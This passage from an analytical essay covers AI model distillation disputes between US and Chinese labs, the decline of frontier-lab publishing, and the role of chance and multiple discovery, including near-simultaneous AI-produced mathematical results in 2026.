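China's commerce ministry rejected the charge against Moonshot and argued that distillation is widespread in both China and the United States, as the Georgetown research centre CSET notes in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies of distillation. The ministry called these claims groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation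 claims, vows countermeasures*.

The ministry is right that distillation is normal. Labs routinely use it on their own models, and American academics have trained on the outputs of closed ones. The United States objects to distillation done covertly, on a large scale and against the seller's terms. Neither government has shown how much distillation helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't quantify its role in Chinese AI as a whole.

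### Blocking the channel

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began sharing information about distillation in April 2026 through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes how Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with filters that redirect suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later made Claude's reasoning harder to extract, because a model's reasoning steps are more useful for training than its answers alone.

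On 12 October Anthropic announced that these measures had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company's figures cover only its own service and the campaigns it can detect. A 90% cut may slow a follower by much less than 90% if it learns more from the first few billion tokens than from the next few hundred billion.

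Anthropic's filters cause problems for some legitimate customers. The company says they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, but some developers had to change their software, and since 24 September customers have had to pay for certain blocked requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the company has given up trillions of tokens of paid traffic and doesn't know how long the protections will hold.

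Labs that distill a rival's model can also switch to a different one. On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign that began in July, and it linked the core group to people associated with Moonshot. A month later, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train the models they released in October, DeepSeek's upgraded V4.1 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* noted that none of the three companies had immediately responded. IBTimes UK describes the sources as largely anonymous and notes that nobody has published account records or training data to support the report.

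If the report is right, blocking access to one teacher model had little effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Anthropic had tightened access to Claude, and its lag of 64 days was shorter than K3's. Its developers may have had a good replacement for Claude, or they may have needed distillation less than the American labs believe. Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag to grow to as much as nine months, but it attributes this to the chip restrictions as well as the blocking.

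### Measuring distillation's share

A lab could answer part of the question by training two copies of one base model, one on a stronger model's answers (distillation) and the other on data from people and the lab's own models. Both copies would get the same amount of reinforcement learning, and an outside group would test them on private tasks. If the distilled copy scored 3.5 points higher on Epoch AI's index, distillation would be worth about three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Ai2 is well placed to do this at small scale because it records where its training data comes from.

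Models that few people can use offer another comparison. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved customers can use. If open-weight models match the hacking skills of Mythos Preview within the usual seven months or so, followers can evidently do well without distilling the leader. A much longer wait would suggest that access matters, though chip shortages might also contribute. (The test isn't perfect, since Fable 5 belongs to the same class of model and is on general sale, with safeguards on hacking.)

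If OpenAI and Google make their models as hard to distil as Anthropic says Claude now is, it will be easier to tell how much followers rely on distillation. Followers should then lose the most ground in coding and tool use, which the campaigns targeted, and less in skills that the distillers ignored. A chip shortage should slow progress more evenly across skills and hold back new base models most. The chip rule's grace period for existing data centres ends in mid-February 2027, so models that finish training before then will show the effect of blocking more clearly. If those models are still only two or three months behind on private coding tests, distillation explains much less of the catch-up than the American labs have claimed.

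## What labs still publish and where researchers work

Rivals would have less reason to distil a leader's models if the leader published its methods. The leading labs usually published theirs until about 2020. They still publish a great deal, but they leave out most of what a competitor would need to build a similar model. Companies have also hired many of the university researchers who might have worked out the same methods and published them.

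### How the labs closed

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to encourage its researchers to publish. It first withheld a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, saying that people might misuse the full one. It released the full model that November. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still described the model's design and sources of training data. In the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI said little more than that the model was a transformer trained on public and licensed data. It cited competition and safety as its reasons for omitting the rest. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason.

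The Washington Post reported that in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company would publish research only after turning it into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

For a decade, technology companies had attracted academics partly by promising they could keep publishing. But by February 2024, the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*.

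The leading labs still publish research on safety, tests of their models' abilities and work in sciences such as biology. They rarely publish how they build their best language models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in the report, 80 were released without their training code and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size.

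### Why a company publishes, and why it stops

Recruiting is probably the main reason a company lets its staff publish. Researchers use papers to show other employers what they can do, so joining a secretive lab limits their future careers. A lab can make up for this with high pay, which leaves it with less need to promise that they can publish. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) puts the earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers in American industry at $1.94 million in 2021, up from $595,000 in 2001. In universities, the top 1% earned $392,000, up from $301,000. These figures are in 2015 dollars and exclude unexercised stock options.

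Companies also recruit at conferences. Sponsors of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, pay $5,000 to $100,000 for booths and other publicity, and Google, Amazon and Facebook sponsored it every year from 2017 to 2025. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found that having a first ICLR paper accepted made students and postdocs about 10 percentage points more likely to join one of that year's sponsors within three years. But a company can recruit this way without publishing, because it only has to read other people's papers.

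A well-known paper also improves a company's reputation. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reports that 12% of company-funded papers at ten top conferences from 2018 to 2022 became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. The funding may not be the cause, since companies may choose to support researchers who are already successful.

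Some publications are useful to a company because rivals adopt them. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it within about five months. Programmers can now build a connection for one company's model and use it with the others, which makes all the models more useful. Anthropic was able to publish the standard without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

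DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a different reason in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that keeping a model closed would protect a lead only for a while, so his company lost nothing by publishing, and that its engineers took pride in seeing others build on their work.

A company risks losing more sales by publishing its research once that research is close to a product. Google gave up few sales by publishing the transformer in 2017, when nobody had a large business selling chatbots. By 2023, a paper on training methods could help a competitor take customers from the company that published it. Labs also cite safety as a reason to withhold research, and outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or competition is the motive because both lead to the same decision.

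### What the conference papers show

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one author from a company peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. But the share of experimental papers that both shared code and used public data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

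Since 2018, papers with company authors have tended to document their experiments more fully than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit work that no longer gives them an edge, or may publish for reputation. If they are right, a rise in shared code at conferences is weak evidence of how open companies are about their best models. The study counted a paper as sharing code if it linked to code, without checking that the link worked or the code was complete.

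Gnewuch and Ruas looked at who paid for the research instead of where its authors worked. They found company funding in the acknowledgements of 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, the last year in their data.

In both studies the decline seems to have begun before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the increased secrecy that followed can't have started it. Companies may not be publishing fewer papers. The five conferences in the first study accepted ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, and a company's share can fall because universities' output grows faster. The number of company papers among the year's 100 most cited dropped after 2022, which better fits the timing of the increased secrecy.

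### Researchers who move to companies

Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to the Census Bureau's employment data and found that the share of AI researchers in the United States who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer other than a college or university, so it includes hospitals as well as technology companies. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%, and its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%. Brian Eastwood, writing for MIT's business school, attributes the shift toward industry partly to companies' computing power and data, which make it easier for them to hire.

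These totals don't show whether moving to a company changes what a person publishes, because people who leave universities may differ from those who stay. Both studies of researchers' careers therefore compare people who moved to companies with people who moved to academic posts.

| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 42,000 AI researchers in the US | 150,000 computer scientists worldwide |
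| Move studied | From a university to industry | To one of six large technology companies |
| Comparison group | People who moved between universities | People who took tenure-track posts |
| Years after the move | 3 | 5 |
| Change in papers per year | −65% | −57% |
| Change in AI papers per year | Not given separately | −46% |
| Change in patents per year | +530% | Not studied |

A researcher who would have written ten papers at a university therefore writes about four at a company. The patent figure is so large partly because few academics patent anything. The chance of getting at least one patent in a year rose by only six percentage points.

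Patents also disclose inventions, so the change isn't purely from openness to secrecy. But patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after it is filed, while open-weight models have recently matched record-setting closed ones in about seven months. A patent also gives its owner the right to stop others from using the invention. Training methods are hard to protect with patents because a company can rarely see how a rival trained its model, so many labs may prefer to keep them secret.

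The two studies are weaker evidence about the present than they seem, because neither covers job moves after 2018. Akcigit and colleagues used moves from 2004 to 2018. Miserocchi and colleagues had data up to 2023 but needed five years of records after each move. The fall in papers therefore began when companies were still known for letting researchers publish, and much of it may reflect time spent on products. The fall could be considerably larger for people who joined a frontier lab after 2022.

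Researchers who moved to companies also published more of the most-cited AI papers, even though they published fewer papers overall. The companies may have given them better equipment and colleagues, or steered them towards popular topics. They published fewer highly cited papers in other areas of computer science.

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 fewer AI papers are published each year because researchers chose the six companies over academic jobs. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published about 12,000 papers in 2024, so the loss is noticeable but modest. It could matter more than its size suggests, because the researchers who joined the companies had been publishing AI papers at a higher rate than those who became academics. The estimate may be too high if people wrote extra papers to get hired, or too low if their output would have kept growing.

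The same study tested whether companies hire people because of their papers. A simple comparison would mislead, because ambitious researchers might both publish more and prefer company jobs. ICLR publishes referees' scores for rejected as well as accepted papers, and its decisions on papers with middling scores depend a good deal on the editor. The researchers compared accepted and rejected authors among about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, giving more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in scores, education and earlier jobs. Among those not already at one of the six companies, acceptance raised the chance of working at one by about 3 percentage points a year later and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years.

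Open academic research helps companies find researchers, whom they then hire for less open work. Some of these researchers don't leave academia entirely but hold a university post alongside their company job, so they can carry ideas both ways.

### Startups that have never led a paper

In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a study of 317 AI companies each worth at least $1 billion. Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable medical research, coined the term "stealth research" for technology that companies promote without publishing evidence.

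According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, the study found that 166 of the companies, or 52%, had never led a research paper. In 2025 the group led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, about 0.1%. Sixteen companies had written 60% of the group's papers and received 92% of its citations. OpenAI received 39% of the citations, but only eight of its about 4,500 employees had written five or more papers.

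The study shows that a company can become very valuable without publishing. It found almost no correlation (0.017) between a company's valuation and its number of papers. The study is much weaker evidence about secrecy at frontier labs. Many AI startups build products on other companies' models and may have little research to publish. The sample covers only startups, so it leaves out Google and Meta, two of the largest publishers. The study also counts only scientific papers, while frontier labs now describe much of their work in blog posts and technical reports. A company that published detailed research only on its own website would be counted as having published nothing.

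Of the 1,988 company authors in the study, 38% also had a post at a university or research institute. Much of what these startups publish may therefore come from people who need papers for their academic careers.

### Transparency scores

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025.

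The rise and fall both owe something to changes in method. In 2024 the team began asking companies to submit reports, and many disclosed facts that they hadn't published before. In 2025 it revised the questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, all of which came in the bottom half. The changes at companies that it scored in both years are a better guide, although the revised questions affect these too:

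| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mistral | −37 |
| Meta | −29 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Google | −6 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Amazon | −2 |

Mistral and Meta account for 66 of the 93 points these six companies lost. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost an average of about eight points, and the new questions might explain a drop of that size. The index can't show the leaders' main policy change, because its first edition appeared in October 2023, seven months after the GPT-4 report.

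Some AI companies have become less open about their models. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with its documents on Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Rivals can learn a fair amount from a lab with a low score. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 in 2025, although all three had released weights. DeepSeek had also published GRPO and MLA, methods that other labs could use. Of the index's 34 questions on how developers build their models, 29 concern data and compute, so at most five can concern algorithms. Other parts cover topics such as usage policies and effects on society, which are important to the public but of little use to a competitor.

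### The developers that still publish

Much of the detailed public information about large models now comes from companies that trail the leading labs. In February 2025 DeepSeek released five sets of the software it uses to train and run models on many chips at once, which is engineering know-how that papers usually leave out. That September *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of DeepSeek's R1 model that put the cost of turning the company's base model into R1 at $294,000. Moonshot and other Chinese developers also publish technical reports alongside their models' weights.

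Ai2 is one of the few developers that publish their training data, so researchers can study how a change in data or method affects the resulting model. Its models are too small and too far from the frontier for researchers to learn from them what the leading labs do, but universities can use them to test ideas without a company's permission.

Some open developers are becoming less open. Mistral, which became known for its open-weight models, had the largest fall in transparency, to 18 points. Alibaba and Meta now keep some of their best models closed. A company that is behind gains attention and outside help by giving a model away, but it has more to lose by doing so once customers will pay for the model. A Chinese lab that reached the frontier might therefore stop publishing too, and the supply of open research depends partly on some capable companies still being behind.

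### Longer leads or slower progress?

Secrecy can protect a lead, but it can also slow everyone down. Suppose three equal leaders, A, B and C, each find four useful methods a year, and a smaller follower finds one. Nobody finds the same method as anybody else, and secrets never leak. The number of new methods that each lab can use in a year then depends on who publishes:

| Who publishes | Lab A | Labs B and C, each | Follower |
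|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Everyone except A | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Only the follower | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Nobody | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Lab A gains an advantage by keeping its methods secret while the others publish, but B and C have the same incentive. Once all three keep their methods secret, A is no longer ahead of B or C, and every lab has access to fewer than half the methods it did before. The leaders are now ahead of the follower, but they are improving more slowly.

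In practice, secrets leak. If every method became known six months after its discovery, all four labs would eventually use all 13 methods a year, and secrecy would only delay each lab's use of the others' methods. Real labs also make many of the same discoveries, which makes secrecy less damaging to the pace of progress but means that several labs pay for the same work.

Past lags suggest that keeping methods secret doesn't protect a leader for very long. OpenAI withheld the training details of both GPT-4 and o1-preview, but on Epoch AI's index open-weight models matched GPT-4 in 16 months and o1-preview in about four. Followers had more money and experience by the time of o1-preview, and perhaps better models to distil, so they might have caught up even sooner if OpenAI had published its method. If OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws saved rivals about six months, as estimated in the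 study of GPT-3's spread, keeping one major method secret might delay rivals by a similar amount.

Leading labs can hire one another's staff and so recover some of what they lose to secrecy. University researchers have fewer ways to learn what the labs know, and may spend months on a problem that a company has already solved. Secrecy therefore probably slows people outside the leading labs the most, though no one has measured this.

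Google could test how much its six-month delay protects it by checking how often another group published the same result as a held-back paper before the six months were up. If that happened often, the delay gave Google little advantage and other groups repeated its work. If rivals usually adopted a method only after Google published it, the delay gave Google most of six months' exclusive use.

Outsiders could compare how quickly rivals adopt published and secret methods. Moonshot took about two months to adapt Muon, a published method, while DeepSeek took four to release R1 after OpenAI released o1-preview without explaining its method. This one comparison proves very little, because the second task was harder and distillation may have helped DeepSeek. But with a few dozen methods, grouped by how much compute and engineering they need, researchers could estimate how many months secrecy adds.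 They would also have to count the secret methods that no rival has found yet, and only the labs could tell them about those.

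## The role of chance in discovery

Keeping a method secret doesn't stop rivals from finding it themselves. If several groups were close to the same discovery, the one that announced it first may owe that to luck as much as to better researchers or more chips.

Luck can affect whether anyone finds an idea, who finds it first, and whether others see its value. All three mattered for backpropagation, the calculation a training algorithm uses to adjust each weight in a neural network. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published its core in 1970 without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos described a version in his 1974 thesis, and Yann LeCun and David Parker each worked out the method in the mid-1980s. It became widely known only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* what it could do.

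### Multiple discovery

Multiple discovery means that two or more people or groups reach the same result independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, two American social scientists, listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They argued that an invention becomes likely once a society has the parts needed to make it. Nobody could build a steamboat before steam engines existed, but afterwards several people did. Inventors also needed ability, but Ogburn and Thomas expected any large population to contain enough able people.

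The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is the normal case, and that a discovery with only one discoverer is what needs explaining. Many apparent single discoveries turn out to be multiples when historians read unpublished notebooks, such as those of the chemist Henry Cavendish. Others would have become multiples if a second scientist hadn't stopped work after seeing the first one's paper. Scientists also behave as if they expect rivals, by rushing to publish or leaving dated notes with an academy. Merton added that several people had independently come up with the theory of multiple discovery.

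The sociologist Robert Merton thought that great scientists mattered even though other people often made the same discoveries independently. Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 of these multiple discoveries, so replacing him would have taken many other people. A leading AI lab could matter in the same way, by reaching many advances early even if rivals would eventually have made each one.

AI researchers have also made the same discovery independently at nearly the same time. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new examples like those in its training data, on 20 December 2013. Three researchers at DeepMind posted essentially the same method 27 days later.

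### The Poisson model

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to predict how often researchers should independently make the same discovery. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples are grabbed by one man, some by several, and others stay on the tree. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the model from the late 1970s and argued that chance could explain much of the pattern without assuming that the discoveries had become inevitable.

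If many people each have a small, independent chance of finding an idea, the number who find it follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

Here k is the number of independent discoverers and μ is the average number per idea. If μ is 1, then:

- P(0) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, so 37% of ideas are never found.
- P(1) is also about 0.37, so 37% have one discoverer.
- The remaining 26% have two or more.

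Therefore, about 42% of the ideas that somebody finds are multiples (26% of all ideas, divided by 63%). The fifty small groups in the earlier example, each with a 2% chance, also average one discovery between them.

| Average discoveries per idea | Never found | Found once | Found more than once | Multiples as a share of ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
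| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

The chance that someone else also makes a lab's discovery is higher than the 42% figure, because each multiple discovery has at least two discoverers. If other researchers together find each idea an average of once, the chance that at least one of them also finds the lab's idea is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. If they find each idea an average of three times, the chance is 95%. A lab is therefore more likely to be an idea's only discoverer if few other people are looking for it.

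When equally good groups find the same idea, chance decides who is first. If two equal labs race for ten discoveries with even odds on each, one of them will win at least seven about 34% of the time. A lab can therefore look clearly better than its rival for a year or two without being better.

### Why lists of multiples mislead

Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples. The model fits them well at first sight:

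| Independent discoverers | Merton and Barber's cases | Expected among 1,000 ideas if μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The totals match only because the model starts with 1,000 ideas. Merton and Barber's list leaves out ideas with one discoverer, and nobody can count undiscovered ideas, so the data can't test the claim that 37% of ideas fall into each group. The list also has far more cases with six or more discoverers than the model predicts, probably because some ideas are much easier to find than others, or attract more people, so a single average doesn't describe them all.

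Lists of multiples miss people who stopped work or never published because someone else got there first. But they may exaggerate how common multiples are in ordinary research, because historians look hardest for rivals to famous discoveries and priority disputes leave plenty of documents. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in the 1960s that Ogburn and Thomas had treated different solutions to one problem as a single invention. It is also hard to prove that two people worked independently when they had read the same papers or knew the same colleagues.

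### Luck and skill over a career

Scientists' careers offer a better test of luck, because they include the failures. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues followed 2,887 physicists and then checked their results in other fields. They counted each paper's citations in its first ten years. A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Scientists often do their best-known work fairly early, mainly because they publish more papers then.

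A stable personal factor mattered as well. The researchers described each paper's impact as

impact = Q × p

where p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. Q belongs to the scientist and hardly changes over a career.

Suppose p is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 or 8. Scientist A has a Q of 1 and scientist B has a Q of 2. If each writes one paper, B's has more impact 63% of the time, they tie 19% of the time, and A's has more in the other 19%. If each writes twenty papers, B has a 99.7% chance of writing at least one with an impact of 16, which A can't reach. Luck strongly affects which of them does better with a single paper, but over a career B almost always does better.

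The same reasoning suggests judging a lab on many releases instead of one, especially since, among models from the same company, the efficient ones got 41 times as much from their compute as the inefficient ones. (Some of that spread comes from deliberate choices, such as distillation.)

Q is calculated from citations, so it may reflect a famous employer, a popular field or good colleagues as well as talent. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2018), Liu, Wang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Q, reported that a scientist's most cited papers tend to come close together, so the timing of success isn't entirely random. A lab that has just had a success may therefore have a better than usual chance of another, perhaps because it is still exploiting the same idea.

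### Unplanned discoveries in AI

AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that aiming directly at an ambitious goal can prevent people from reaching it, because the steps towards it often don't look like progress. In one of their experiments, simulated robots had to find their way out of a maze with dead ends. An algorithm solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs when it favoured robots that got closer to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when it favoured robots that ended up somewhere new.

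A maze with misleading dead ends suits their argument, and some AI progress has been much more predictable. Scaling laws let labs plan larger models with reasonable confidence that they would predict text better. But several known advances did involve accidents:

- In 2017 Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative, though nobody had trained it to do so. This encouraged OpenAI to keep training models to predict text, which led to GPT.
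- Noam Shazeer joined the transformer project after overhearing a conversation about it as he walked past a colleague's desk, according to Steven Levy's history in *Wired*.
- Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI were training small networks to do arithmetic and left some runs going for days instead of hours. Networks that had only memorised their examples had by then learned the general rule, an effect now called grokking.

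People retell the accidents that led to discoveries and forget the rest, so these stories can't show how often accidents matter. Each discovery also required someone to notice what had happened. A lab with spare chips can leave more experiments running, so it will have more useful accidents.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win by luck, because it suits the computers and software available, even if it isn't better than the alternatives. Chipmakers developed graphics chips for video games, and these happened to be good at the calculations that neural networks need. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, Hooker notes, other researchers did the same task with two ordinary processors and four graphics chips.

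The transformer may owe some of its success to the luck of suiting the chips already available. During training it can process all the words in a passage at once, which uses a graphics chip efficiently, while an LSTM has to process them in order. An equally good idea that needed a different kind of chip might have failed.

The hardware lottery has more effect on which ideas win than on which lab wins, because most labs use similar chips. A rich company can improve its odds, however. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and can fit them to the methods its researchers want to use. Chinese labs that move to Huawei's chips may find that some American methods run badly on them and some neglected ideas run well.

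### Two committees, one set of papers

Even a good idea may need luck to get noticed. In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference gave 166 submissions to two separate committees. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, and they disagreed on 43, or 26%. Each rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% of the submissions, and each would have rejected more than three quarters of the other's choices. Their decisions were better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

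The organisers repeated the test in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. The committees mostly agreed on which papers were poor but had much more trouble choosing among the rest. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later found no correlation between the referees' quality scores for the accepted papers and how often those papers were cited.

In 2014 the conference also rejected the paper in which Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named distillation. Dean has said that a referee thought it unlikely to have much impact. The rejection didn't hold the idea back for long, because the three were well known and could post the paper online. An unknown student might lose a job offer after the same decision. A lab that announces its own models depends much less on this kind of luck, and so does a researcher whose method is easy to test, as Keller Jordan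 showed when he published Muon on a blog.

### The simultaneous results of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI labs produced several near-simultaneous results in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

| Problem | First to publish | Second to publish | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of fluid flow | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, 8 September | OpenAI, 8 September | Hours |
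| Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI, 26 October | Anthropic, 26 October | Hours |
| VP versus VNP | Anthropic, 23 November | OpenAI, 23 November | About 6 hours |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, is about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The hypothesis held that the time needed grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. OpenAI found an algorithm whose time grows more slowly. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main part of the bound as

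2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so no fixed c can work.

OpenAI's model produced the refutation on 16 October, and the computer check finished the next day, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*. Anthropic says its internal model also found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* describes the two proofs as almost identical. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, said he was completely shocked that it all happened on one day.

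The exact match of dates was probably luck. If both models were bound to find the refutation within the same two months, and every day was equally likely, they would find it on the same day about once in 60 times. Luck is a less likely explanation for both finding it within two months, after 27 years in which nobody had succeeded. Both labs had models of similar ability, presumably trained on much the same papers, and were trying them on famous open problems. So the two labs may have worked separately, as Anthropic's paper says, without being independent in the sense that the Poisson model requires.

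The order of publication also did not reliably show who had a result first. Three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof easier to read before the company released it. If Anthropic had published its result during those ten days, it would have announced first.

The hypothesis may also have survived so long partly because few people were trying to refute it. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, an AFP interview with three experts on the problem, notes that Ryan Williams of MIT had long doubted it publicly, but hundreds of studies had relied on it. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof.

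The VP versus VNP problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can quickly calculate the determinant of a large table. Valiant conjectured that they could not do the same for the permanent using only additions and multiplications. Anthropic proved him right, and OpenAI did so a few hours later, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts.

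Anthropic showed that the number of steps for an n-by-n table must grow at least as fast as 2^((log n)^(4/3)), ignoring a constant in the exponent. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar. Each proof compresses the calculation in some way and ends with diagonalization, an old method that constructs an object differing from every item on a list. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* puts the two results about six hours apart and notes that the approaches and some parts of the proofs differ.

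The different bounds suggest that OpenAI didn't simply rewrite Anthropic's proof. Six hours is also very little time to find a proof of this kind, write it up and have a computer check it. OpenAI had probably done most of the work already and may have published that day because Anthropic had.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

There is much weaker evidence that the September results on fluids were independent. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions can break down, for instance by giving an infinite speed. Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on this problem with Alpöge, who works for Anthropic but took part in a personal capacity. On 8 September they published a proof of such a breakdown for the Euler equations, a simpler version without friction. Hours later, OpenAI announced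 a proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations. Both proofs allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

According to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*, Buckmaster said OpenAI had turned to the problem only after hearing about his work. A rumour was already circulating that one of Anthropic's models had solved Navier–Stokes, but Fortune (2026) reported that this was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. He has said he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

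Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denied any ties to other research. Its researcher Sébastien Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Buckmaster said that OpenAI had proposed a paper without Alpöge's name, but Bubeck denies asking for that.

Even if OpenAI saw none of the drafts, the rumour could have helped it. A lab can choose from thousands of unsolved problems, and news that somebody is close to solving one makes it a much better bet. Both sides also benefited from earlier work. Buckmaster credits the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years studying breakdowns caused by an outside force. The September results are therefore a poor example of independent discovery, but they show how briefly a lead may last once a rival knows where to look.

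### Buying more attempts

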